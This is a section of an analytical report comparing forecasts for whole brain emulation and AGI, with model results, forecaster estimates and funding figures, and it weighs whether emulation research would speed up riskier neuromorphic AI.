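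## Forecasts of the two dates and of the gap between them

Delaying AGI by a few months, or even a year, could change whether it or brain emulation comes first only if the two were likely to arrive close together. Most forecasters expect AGI to arrive decades before emulation. But they disagree widely about both dates, and some put AGI late enough that emulation has a real chance of coming first.

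### A model of when emulation will arrive

The most explicit forecast of emulation is Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). A Monte Carlo model deals with unknown quantities by drawing each one at random from a plausible range, working out the result, and repeating this many times. Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap, ran his program 100,000 times. Each run goes like this:

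1. The program draws a level of detail, centred on detailed electrical modelling of neurons (roughly level 5 of the roadmap), and converts it into the computing power that one emulation needs to run at normal speed.
2. It draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with equal chances for each tenfold range.
3. It takes a random sample of historical data on the price of computing, fits an S-shaped curve to the sample, and finds the year in which the budget will buy enough.
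4. It picks a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin. It then adds about ten years, give or take ten, for the scanner, and a much more variable time for the neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
5. Emulation arrives when the hardware, the scanner and the neuroscience are all ready.

If one run gave 2051 for hardware, 2043 for scanning and 2060 for neuroscience, for example, it would count as an arrival in 2060.

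In 20 per cent of the runs, computers never become powerful enough for emulation. Among the runs in which emulation arrives, only 2.4 per cent have it before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Across all runs, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent.

Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Sandberg thought the last requirement would affect how much warning people get. If it is hardware, researchers will have working emulations of small animals for years before they can afford a human one. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress.

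The results depend heavily on how the price of computing will fall. Sandberg also tried other historical data, collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and an exponential curve that never levels off.

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
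| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, in principle |

With the Nordhaus data, the overall chance of emulation by 2059 is only about 25 per cent because half the runs fail. The forecast looks more optimistic because its median, which is five years earlier, counts only the successful runs.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that the S-shaped curve in an earlier version of the model puts an absolute floor under the cost of computing, and that the cost nearly reaches this floor by about 2040. His objection is reasonable, but using an exponential curve, which has no floor, moves the forecast for emulation half a century later. The exponential curve follows the slow average of the whole historical record, whereas the S-shaped curve can follow the faster progress after 2000 until it levels off.

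Some of the S-shaped curves are also impossible. In the most optimistic 5 per cent, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy some 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. This probably has little effect on the median, because something other than computing power usually determines when emulation arrives in those runs. But it shows that the curves do little to constrain forecasts of the distant future. Sandberg asks readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

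Twelve years later, Sandberg's assumptions about hardware look too pessimistic and those about scanning too optimistic. By the unpruned estimate in djbinder's memo, renting 40,000 chips to run one emulation for a year would cost about $700 million, which is already within Sandberg's range of budgets. But his model leaves out the cost of the scan, which would be about $1 billion to $4 billion with expansion microscopy, by the memo's estimates. Another paper from the same year, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), considered whether emulation was plausible by 2063. It named tiny probes that could collect data inside a living brain as one of the two greatest uncertainties, and no one can yet record the activity of a whole mammalian brain.

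### Newer estimates for emulation

Schons, who led the 2025 report with Zanichelli, bases his dates on the current state of the technology. On optimistic assumptions about funding and progress, he expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He would add ten years to the mouse date and 20 to 50 years to the human date, which would put the human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Either cost could be ten times higher.

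These dates assume that researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's. Schons writes in the Asimov Press essay that emulations of simple organisms such as flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and that readers may well live to see a human one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which describes the same report, also puts human emulation a few decades away.

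djbinder broadly accepts Schons's dates but thinks he is aiming at something less than a copied person. His late-2040s emulation would apparently be a generic human brain that cannot form lasting memories. The contract lawyer's emulation, which remembers her clients and learns about new ones, would come later still.

Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, has combined 173 people's estimates in *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019). In October 2025 the median was November 2073. The middle half of the distribution ran from 2042 to 2207, so the combined forecast was even less certain than the one from Sandberg's model.

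### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because people define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, reviewed forecasting methods and found that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while the last large survey of AI researchers, by AI Impacts, gave much later dates. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

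The table also includes the most recent Metaculus figures, from late October 2026, and the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a conversation test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learn an old video game | September 2027 |
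| Metaculus, "general AI" | Pass a two-hour conversation test, answer questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Take over every occupation | 2116 |

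The Forecasting Research Institute's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and its median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Under that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 50 per cent, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent.

The 69 years between the two AI Impacts dates are hard to explain. Sarma and colleagues think the later date allows for the time businesses take to adopt the technology. But respondents were instructed to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt, and machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Many respondents evidently gave very different answers to nearly the same question. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

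That survey dates from 2023, before most of the recent progress. Its median date for high-level machine intelligence was already 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted one year before. The Metaculus medians in July 2026 were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI, so in about three months they also moved earlier, by almost one year and almost two years respectively.

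None of this proves the early dates are right. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check how good AGI forecasters are, because too few of their forecasts have come due. Metaculus' tests are also easier than AGI as this report defines it, which is the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. A system could assemble the model car and still be unable to run a research project. The experts' dates fit this report's definition better, although the experts may be slow to respond to new evidence.

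The middle half of the Metaculus distribution for the general AI question runs from March 2028 to October 2036. In Sandberg's main results, only 2.4 per cent of successful emulations arrive before 2040. If both are roughly right, emulation has very little chance of coming first unless AGI takes much longer than most Metaculus forecasters expect.

### What people say about the order

Few surveys have asked about the order directly. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom came close in an older survey, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises, by asking which research approaches might contribute the most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several from a list. Among participants at conferences on AGI, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited authors in AI did. The groups gave very similar answers about the other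 approaches.

The result shows that leading AI researchers saw little use for emulation, but it does not show that 46 per cent of the conference participants expected emulation to come first. A participant could have chosen it because brain scans might inspire better AI designs, or alongside three other approaches that she considered more promising. People who attend AGI conferences may also be unusually interested in unconventional ways of reaching AGI.

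Metaculus has asked a more precise question since 2016. Under the rules in *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, emulation counts as first if somebody simulates the connections in a brain to create a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human before any other digital system matches most or all core human cognitive abilities. In October 2025, the 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1.3 per cent chance of coming first, according to *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016).

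If neither technology exists by 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous and no forecast counts as right or wrong. The 1.3 per cent therefore excludes futures in which neither arrives by then, such as one in which emulation comes first in 2075. A similar question without this condition, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, stood at 0.5 per cent with 92 forecasters on the October 2026 Metaculus list.

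Estimates this low deserve some caution. Forecasters who must wait until 2060 for a result have little reason to work out whether the probability is 0.5 or 3 per cent, and the people who use Metaculus may share a view of AI. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for emulation to be more likely to come first.

### Calculating the chance that emulation comes first

Anyone who has a forecast for each date can work out the chance for herself. She divides the future into periods. For each period, she multiplies the chance that emulation arrives in it by the chance that AGI has not arrived by then, and adds up the results. With E and A again as the dates of the first emulation and the first AGI:

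P(E < A) = the sum over all periods of P(E falls in the period) × P(A has not come by then)

The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. The chances of emulation come from Sandberg's main results, reduced by a fifth to allow for the runs in which emulation never succeeds. The fast AGI forecast starts from Metaculus' 25 per cent chance that general AI will not yet exist in late 2036, and the slow one starts from the AI Impacts median of 2047. The other chances of "no AGI yet" are invented. Each applies to roughly the middle of its period, except in the first row, where it applies to the late 2030s because nearly all the chance of emulation falls then.

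| Period | Emulation arrives | No AGI yet (fast) | Emulation first (fast) | No AGI yet (slow) | Emulation first (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 1.9% | 25% | 0.5% | 65% | 1.2% |
| 2040–2053 | 18.1% | 12% | 2.2% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 2053–2064 | 20% | 6% | 1.2% | 40% | 8.0% |
| 2064–2080 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 30% | 6.0% |
| After 2080 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Total | 80% | | about 5% | | about 28% |

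Emulation has about a 5% chance of coming first under the fast forecast and more than a 25% chance under the slow one. In the fast case, nine tenths of that chance comes from futures in which AGI has still not been built by the end of 2040. The chance therefore depends mainly on how likely AI is to get stuck for decades, and very little on whether the median for AGI is 2030 or 2032. Recent benchmark results provide little evidence about how likely such a long delay is.

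The early dates for emulation matter just as much. Someone who thinks emulation has no chance before 2064, because the science of how synapses change will take that long, would cross out the first three rows. That leaves about 1 per cent in the fast case and 10 per cent in the slow one. The first figure is close to the Metaculus forecast.

The forecast for emulation should also assume a world without AGI. Sandberg's model is suitable because it leaves AGI out. Many other forecasts also include futures in which AGI arrives first and builds the emulations. A future in which a superintelligent AI creates an emulation in 2035 makes the average forecast date earlier, but it doesn't make emulation more likely to come first.

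### Why the two dates are linked

Multiplying the chances in this way is incorrect because the two dates are not independent. Learning one would change the forecast for the other. Much of the recent fall in the projected cost of a mouse connectome depends on AI software, and better AI could also help researchers fit models of neurons to recordings and choose which experiments to run. If emulation arrives early, good AI will probably be one of the reasons, so AGI may already exist by then.

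This makes the totals in the table too high. In the slow case, for instance, the chance that AGI does not yet exist in the 2040s is 50 per cent. But if somebody built an emulation in 2046, the software needed to trace 86 billion neurons would be a sign that AI had advanced further than in the slow forecast, and the chance that AGI still did not exist might be only 25 per cent. That would halve the row's contribution, from 9 per cent to 4.5.

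The Metaculus forecasts seem to allow for such a link. Forecasters give a 25 per cent chance that the first emulation will arrive before 2042. If the two dates were independent and there were a 25 per cent chance that AGI had not arrived by then, emulation would come first in about 6 per cent of futures, even without counting later decades. The forecasters put the chance at about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions, but anyone who believes both forecasts must think that if emulation comes early, AGI will usually have produced it.

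Other causes could delay both technologies. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would hold back AI training, brain simulation and the software that traces neurons. A delay that affected both equally would not make emulation more likely to come first.

Some influences work in the opposite direction. AI companies compete with brain research for programmers and computing time, so an AI boom could slow emulation, and a collapse in AI investment could free talented people to work on it. A ban on advanced AI that left neuroscience alone would hold back AGI without stopping emulation. In those futures, the simple multiplication understates emulation's chance. At present such a ban seems unlikely and AI does help brain mapping, so assuming independence probably overstates emulation's chance.

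### People and money

Sandberg's model assumes that somebody will start a serious scanning project within 30 years and be able to pay for it. Fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation, less than half the number of AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI. They are also scattered across academic laboratories, as Asimov Press notes, whereas an AI company can put hundreds of people on a single model.

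The difference in funding is even greater. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder estimates that emulation receives in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI research and development receives $100 billion to $200 billion. If emulation receives $30 million, AI receives between 3,000 and 7,000 times as much.

Emulation also benefits from neuroscience done for other reasons, but it is unclear how much. The memo's main text puts global spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, a figure taken from the 2025 report. The memo's appendix uses $1 billion to $2 billion in one place and $2 billion to $4 billion in another for the parts relevant to computation. The highest of these figures is at most 4 per cent of what AI receives.

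djbinder expects spending on emulation to grow, but not by nearly enough for Schons's timetable. If AGI is 20 years away, the memo projects that the field will have spent about $3 billion by then. This would cover a mouse at Schons's price of $1 billion. A human emulation at tens of billions would cost several times everything the field is expected to spend between now and 2046. Schons's late 2040s therefore depend on a large new source of funds, such as a government programme, as well as on the science going to plan.

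The ratio of several thousand to one probably exaggerates AI's lead in useful work, because emulation researchers can use the H100 and the neural networks that trace nerve fibres without having paid to invent them. They spend mainly on microscopes, tissue and people who understand both. But they still need experiments on real neurons, which the AI industry has little reason to fund. AI companies can also sell each improved model and put the revenue into the next one, while an emulation project must raise most of its money before it has anything to sell.

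### How soon emulation could follow AGI

If AGI comes first, the wait for emulation could be much shorter than today's forecasts suggest. djbinder asks how quickly a superintelligent AI could produce an emulation, assuming it could handle software, data analysis and experimental design with almost no effort. The remaining work is physical and has to be done one step after another.

| Step | Time in the memo |
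|---|---|
| Find out how neurons change over time | 3–12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, and check its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |
| Sum of the three | 7–20 months |

The first step is slow because each batch of neurons has to mature in its dish. If computer simulations can replace most of the experiments, researchers might need only two batches, one to work out the rules and another to test them, which would take three to six months. Otherwise, they would need three or four batches and up to a year. The mouse stage has to wait for the first results, because a scan is no use without rules for running it, and the human scan has to wait for the mouse stage.

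djbinder gives about six months as the very optimistic total, although the shortest times add up to seven, and says that more than twelve is more realistic. The memo's summary is more cautious again, saying that emulation could come several years after AGI but probably not several months after.

The memo describes its estimate of 7 to 20 months as the time from AGI to emulation, but the estimate actually starts from superintelligence. An AI that only matched human researchers would speed up the work without solving every problem of analysis. The median Metaculus forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months, with the middle half running from about 8 to 117 months. Adding the median to the memo's estimate gives roughly three to four years from weakly general AI to emulation.

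Even that is hard to reconcile with the other Metaculus dates. Twenty-eight months after September 2027 would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Superintelligence can hardly arrive before general AI, unless the robotic part of the general AI test takes longer than everything else. The two dates come from different groups of forecasters, and someone using them to plan an emulation project could be off by years if they counted from the wrong milestone.

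The memo's timetable for the human scan also requires many microscopes. Its plan for a one-year scan uses 16,000, so a two-month scan would need 96,000, with components costing $5 billion to $10 billion. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. If identifying enough proteins took three rounds of staining, the project would need either about 288,000 microscopes or more time.

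A superintelligent AI might organise the factories very well, but the factories would have to build the microscopes during the five to sixteen months set aside for the first two steps. The project would therefore have to order the microscopes before work on the mouse had shown what the scan must record. Waiting for those results would be safer but would add the whole manufacturing time to the total.

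Scanning a mouse brain would be easier than checking the emulation made from it. A mouse brain is about 2,400 times smaller than a human one, so the same method would need only about seven microscope-years, and 80 microscopes could finish in a month. Researchers can test whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze or learns to fear a sound, but they cannot ask whether it still cares about the same things. The tests could therefore miss the gradual change of personality that would matter most in a person.

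The three steps leave out the time needed to test the human emulation. The emulated lawyer's family and colleagues might want to see her live through at least a year before trusting her with anything important, which would take about ten weeks at the memo's top speed of five times normal. A careful project might also emulate a monkey before a person, as djbinder suggests.

Some of the memo's assumptions could instead be too pessimistic. Human researchers may work out many of the rules for neurons before AGI arrives, or a superintelligent AI may find a way to simulate the chemistry with little computing power. A project could also scan a donated human brain while work on the mouse continued, at the risk of having to start again with another donor. This overlap would save two to four months if everything went well.

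A larger doubt is whether anyone would pay for an emulation. According to djbinder, one would cost far more than an AI system doing the same work. Whoever controlled the first AGI would have to spend about $10 billion and a great deal of computing power on a product with no obvious commercial advantage, perhaps while trying to keep ahead of rivals. They might still fund it to save a dying person, or because they trusted a particular human mind more than an artificial one.

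Forecasters either give such reasons little weight or doubt that the technical work could go so quickly. The forecast on will_aldred's Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* (2024) was 1 per cent in November 2025, with 76 forecasters. By late October 2026 it had risen to 4.5 per cent, with 85.

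## How brain research can speed up AI instead

Spending more on emulation to improve its poor odds could also speed up AI. The money would pay for computers, microscopes and neuroscience, and AI developers could use many of the results long before any emulation worked. If a laboratory found out how the cortex learns, for example, it would meet one of the requirements for emulating the contract lawyer, but it would also give AI developers a method they could start testing within weeks.

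### Who can use each input

Emulation needs more computing power than any other route because it has to reproduce biological detail that engineers can leave out. djbinder estimates that one emulation would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and cites a central estimate 600 times lower, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a program that did the brain's thinking more efficiently. A single H100 can reach the lower figure on the dense matrix arithmetic that AI models use. If somebody knew the brain's methods, and those methods suited such chips, a shortage of hardware would hardly delay neuromorphic AI. Further hardware progress therefore does more for emulation than for neuromorphic AI.

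More hardware probably helps trained models even more, as they have improved largely by getting bigger. It could also encourage riskier ways of building AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on a late chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises his worry that developers with more hardware will need less understanding and rely more on brute force. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) gives the example of genetic algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection. Even if the first programs had roughly the right goals, later generations might not keep them.

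Brain imaging favours emulation much more clearly. A map of an adult's brain mostly records what that person has learned, which an emulation needs but a neuromorphic AI does not. Recordings of a living brain are more useful to AI developers because they may show how it learns.

Computational neuroscience, which supplies the functional model, has the most to offer neuromorphic AI. Eth observes that neuromorphic AI depends more on conceptual understanding, while emulation depends more on details. An AI developer might need only a correct rule for how synapses in the cortex change. A study of ion channels in one rare cell type could be essential to an emulation but useless for AI.

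### Bostrom's technology coupling

Bostrom calls this problem "technology coupling" in *Superintelligence*. A coupling exists when developing one technology tends strongly to lead to another, either because the second is a necessary step towards the first or because it is the obvious thing to develop next. Couplings complicate differential technological development, the policy of speeding up some technologies relative to others so that they arrive in a safer order, because hurrying towards a good technology doesn't help if the only way to reach it is through a very bad one.

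Even if emulation would be the best form of AGI to get first, engineered AI the second best and neuromorphic AI the worst, a campaign for emulation could lead to the worst outcome. It might teach people enough about the brain to build neuromorphic AI before any emulation worked. Without the campaign, they could have got engineered AI first.

Bostrom called the strength of this coupling debatable, because emulation requires models of small parts of the brain but no theory of how people think. Still, he expected an emulation project to collect a lot of anatomical data and improve models of cortical circuits. Researchers might discover, for instance, whether the cortex has a standard processing unit and how such units learn. He thought this gave neuromorphic AI a good chance of arriving first. In a 2014 article he added that a cruder emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, would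 probably come before a faithful one. The research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI even before the cruder emulation, he wrote.

Bostrom had two reasons for ranking neuromorphic AI as less safe than either emulation or AI engineered from scratch. People who build a machine from scratch usually need to understand how it will work, whereas people who copy parts of an existing one can get by without understanding them. People could also emulate a brain without understanding it, but a faithful emulation would have human motives. By default, a neuromorphic AI would not have human motives, and its builders would not understand it. Bostrom meant the ranking to hold only on average, and accepted that some engineered designs would be more dangerous than some neuromorphic ones.

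How much the ranking matters depends on how large the differences are. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if emulation comes first, 60 per cent if engineered AI does and 40 per cent if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that a research programme makes engineered AI five percentage points less likely to come first, emulation one point more likely and neuromorphic AI four points more likely. The chance of a good outcome then falls by 0.6 percentage points (1 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6). To do any good, the programme would have to move more than half of the five points to emulation. If neuromorphic AI had a 58 per cent chance of going well, moving more than one eleventh of them would be enough.

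The gap between engineered and neuromorphic AI has probably narrowed since 2014. Bostrom was comparing neuromorphic AI with machines whose builders understood them, but developers don't understand large trained models very well either. These models also don't have human motives by default, although they are trained on human writing. The remaining argument for his ranking is that developers have spent several years learning to correct language models, and some of what they learned might not work on a system that learns differently.

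### Eth's J-curve and the case for neural probes

Eth accepts that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three and plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. The curve starts at the left with AGI that is not based on the brain at all. As designs become more brain-like, safety at first falls, because they get messier and harder to align with any chosen values. Safety then rises steeply close to an exact copy, because the copy has human values, and ends higher than it began.

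The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on measurements, so nobody knows how closely a copy must match the brain before safety starts to rise. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and emulation. The emulation Schons hopes for in the late 2040s seems to be of this generic kind, and it could fall in the curve's dip.

Eth gives several reasons for preferring emulation to de novo AGI. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, and could examine an emulation similarly. Small mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable because brains cope with small disturbances. The world also already contains billions of human-level minds, and none has taken over. Finally, the brain's messy structure would make an emulation hard to improve quickly, which would leave people time to stop a dangerous one. The point about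 small mistakes is weaker if djbinder is right that brains tolerate errors in their fast signals but not in the slow processes behind learning and mood.

Like Bostrom, Eth thinks a push for emulation is worthwhile only if it does not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He proposes nanoscale neural probes as a technology that meets this condition. These probes are small enough to take measurements inside individual cells and synapses of a living brain, and many working together could follow whole circuits.

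Eth's argument depends on how much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells. Neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies. They use around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signalling chemicals, and they also influence one another through electric fields and fluid outside the synapses. Existing instruments cannot follow all this across a large circuit in a living brain, and cells in a dish may behave differently. Eth concludes that emulation is unlikely without probes. Neuromorphic AI could probably be built without them, because its builders need general principles and can invent substitutes for whatever they don't understand.

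Eth admits that probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AGI. He replies that neuromorphic AI and emulation are so similar that they will probably arrive close together, while de novo AGI may arrive much earlier or later than both. A small speed-up is more likely to change the order in a close race. For example, if neuromorphic AI were due in 2058 and emulation in 2060, and probes brought them forward by three and six years respectively, emulation would arrive in 2054, a year before neuromorphic AI.

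The reply fails if emulation is far behind. If emulation were due in 2075, the same probes would bring it forward to 2069 and neuromorphic AI from 2058 to 2055, so emulation would still arrive 14 years after neuromorphic AI. And if de novo AGI arrives in 2045, the probes don't affect which comes first.

The case for probes has weakened since 2017. Zanichelli and colleagues' plan, to learn the rules in small animals first, is meant to work without recordings of whole mammalian brains. If it does, emulation won't need the probes. Probes that could record changes in synapses would also give AI developers data about learning that they now lack. Eth's more general advice may hold up better. He recommends speeding up protective technologies rather than trying to slow risky ones, partly because far fewer people work on protective technologies, so each additional researcher makes a bigger difference.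 A campaign to slow research might also persuade only the careful people to leave.

### Whether partial progress is useless or dangerous

One critic thinks that almost any serious research on emulation does harm. In an online essay, the critic uses the term "partial brain emulation" for a working model of any part or aspect of the brain that contributes to human intelligence. Such a model need not speak or think, and an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count.

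The critic argues that any knowledge about the brain powerful enough to bring emulation much closer will also reach AI companies, which are better than anyone at turning such knowledge into products. On this view, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and it is much more likely to stall partway. The critic says that solving anything between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, but thinks a finished emulation would probably be worth its considerable risks.

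The critic considers several ways out:

- **Do everything in secret.** The project would have to be large and last for years without a leak, which the critic finds implausible.
- **Copy the brain without understanding it.** Tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and they will probably be able to do that much earlier.
- **Leave out learning.** The emulation might then behave like the person for half a minute. The critic guesses that this would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

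The first half of the dilemma is easier to reject. A complete human connectome would finish one of the largest jobs in emulation, but it could not run or learn anything by itself. Better ways to preserve tissue and cheaper microscopes would also bring emulation closer without making AI more capable. The critic defines emulation research as work that helps to reproduce the structure behind human intelligence. This definition excludes much of that work, which makes the dilemma seem harder to escape than it is.

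The second half assumes that whatever makes brains powerful would also improve AI. djbinder's reference model needs 3.45 million operations a second to simulate one neuron, not counting its synapses. The lawyer's emulation might require exactly this model, but an AI company would adopt it only if it outperformed the company's own, far simpler artificial neurons for the same money. Much of a neuron's machinery may exist to keep the cell alive, and an AI doesn't need that machinery.

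The dilemma does hold for the rules of learning. An emulation needs them to last more than a few minutes, and AI developers would like them too, because people learn from a handful of examples and keep learning all their lives. AI has borrowed little from brains so far, but the critic can reply that neuroscience has not yet progressed far enough to offer much, and that a project close to a real emulation would change that.

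### Byrnes's exception for brain mapping

Byrnes draws on the distinction between a map and a learning rule to argue that connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, is worth speeding up. In his theory, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits, including those behind human social instincts. He wants researchers to understand the latter two regions before anyone works out how the cortex learns, ideally long before. If the order were reversed, developers would have algorithms capable of AGI, but might want to make their AI compassionate and not know how.

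He thinks neuroscientists are working in the wrong order. Nearly all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning systems, and look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where they connect to those systems. These researchers ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain decides what counts as a reward.

Better maps would help most with the parts of the brain Byrnes wants to understand first, such as the hypothalamus. A connectome of the cortex would mainly show what the brain has learned, much as a list of a trained network's weights would, and only indirectly how it learned. Researchers have also already published a vast number of papers on how the cortex is built. In the hypothalamus, each circuit has its own design, and few scientists trace one unless it is relevant to a disease, as the hunger circuits are to obesity.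 Maps alone would not explain these circuits, but they would make the work much easier. Byrnes would particularly like human data, because he suspects that human social instincts differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

A stored human connectome would also keep emulation an option for when the rest of the science was ready. Byrnes encourages support for Eon Systems' mapping work for both reasons, although he doubts the company can simulate what it maps. He had gathered from someone in the field that whole primate connectomes might be possible in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. The primate date now looks very optimistic, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

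The exception seems right for a plain wiring diagram, but an emulation project would also want to record which proteins sit at each synapse, and Zanichelli and colleagues want to pair such scans with recordings of brain activity in the same animals. Each addition makes the map more useful for emulation and more informative about how synapses change. A funder who followed Byrnes would pay for microscopes and wiring diagrams but be warier of experiments on learning, even though missing knowledge about learning is a major obstacle to emulation.

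### What neuroscience has given AI

The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified versions of real ones, and every large language model is still built from units distantly derived from them. Bostrom lists several later AI techniques that also came from the study of living things, including reinforcement learning, from behaviourist psychology, and genetic algorithms, from evolutionary theory.

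djbinder reads the same history much less generously. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are the best case for influence from the brain. But they apply one set of learned connections at every position in an image, which is biologically implausible. A method called temporal difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions, is another favourite example. Its inventor derived it from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a similar signal in dopamine neurons nearly a decade later. Many of the recent improvements in AI, such as better training recipes and more careful selection of data, owe nothing to brains.

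An appendix to djbinder's memo uses this history to estimate neuroscience's share of the major advances in AI. That share might be 20 per cent over the whole history of the field, about 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. Spending suggests 2 per cent or less, since AI companies would presumably pay for much more neuroscience if it helped them more. That inference is shaky, because companies can seldom keep rivals from using a discovery about the brain and so have a reason to let universities pay for the research. The appendix's final estimate averages 3 per cent, with zero as the most likely value.

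To estimate how much a one-off $100 million for emulation would speed up AGI, the appendix multiplies this share by the fraction that the money would add to a year's relevant neuroscience.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product, as a fraction of a year | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
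| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The time saved by an extra $100 million does not depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI is T years away and the world spends N dollars a year on relevant neuroscience, the extra money raises total spending over that period by a fraction of $100 million/(N × T). Neuroscience supplies 3 per cent of the progress, so the time saved is T × 0.03 × $100 million/(N × T), and T cancels. The appendix labels its results "per year of AI timeline", which would turn 0.8 days into about 15 days if AGI were 20 years away. That label is wrong for a single payment, but it would be right if the $100 million were spent every year.

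The central estimate uses an N of about $1.4 billion. The memo's other figures for N range from $0.5 billion, which gives 2.2 days, to $4 billion, which gives about seven hours. The choice of N hardly matters compared with two other assumptions.

This estimate assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. A critic of emulation research would disagree, because emulation projects study the machinery of intelligence directly. If they helped AI ten times as much per dollar, $100 million would bring AGI forward by about a week. But $100 million is much too little to produce a human emulation. Without that multiplier, and if the effect grows in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks on the central figures and by a year on the high ones.

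A small average effect can also reflect a small chance of a large one. In one case in the appendix, neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance per decade of finding something AI has been missing, and the discovery saves five years. Using the central spending figure, $100 million is about 0.7 per cent of a decade's spending on relevant neuroscience, so it has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of paying for that discovery. The average saving is still less than three days, but a funder may reasonably dislike a 1 in 700 chance of losing five years that people could have spent making AI safe.

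### Where the worry still applies

Some investors are now betting that such a discovery is possible. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Thomas Reardon, who had led work on Meta's Neural Band, was raising money for a company called Flourish. By June it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company wants to build AI that uses far less power than language models, and says a server's graphics card needs about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. Its long-term bet is that neuroscientists and AI researchers can together find the brain's "core algorithm" and build systems that learn continuously, according to a summary of *Wired*'s reporting in Slashdot's *Jeff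 Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

If emulation research receives about $30 million a year, Flourish has raised nearly 17 years' worth in one round. A well-funded company is therefore waiting for any published finding about how the cortex learns, though its funding is not evidence that a core algorithm exists. Flourish could also weaken the case against emulation by finding the algorithm itself. An emulation project would then have less to reveal to AI developers, and even the critic allows that racing to finish an emulation could make sense in that case.

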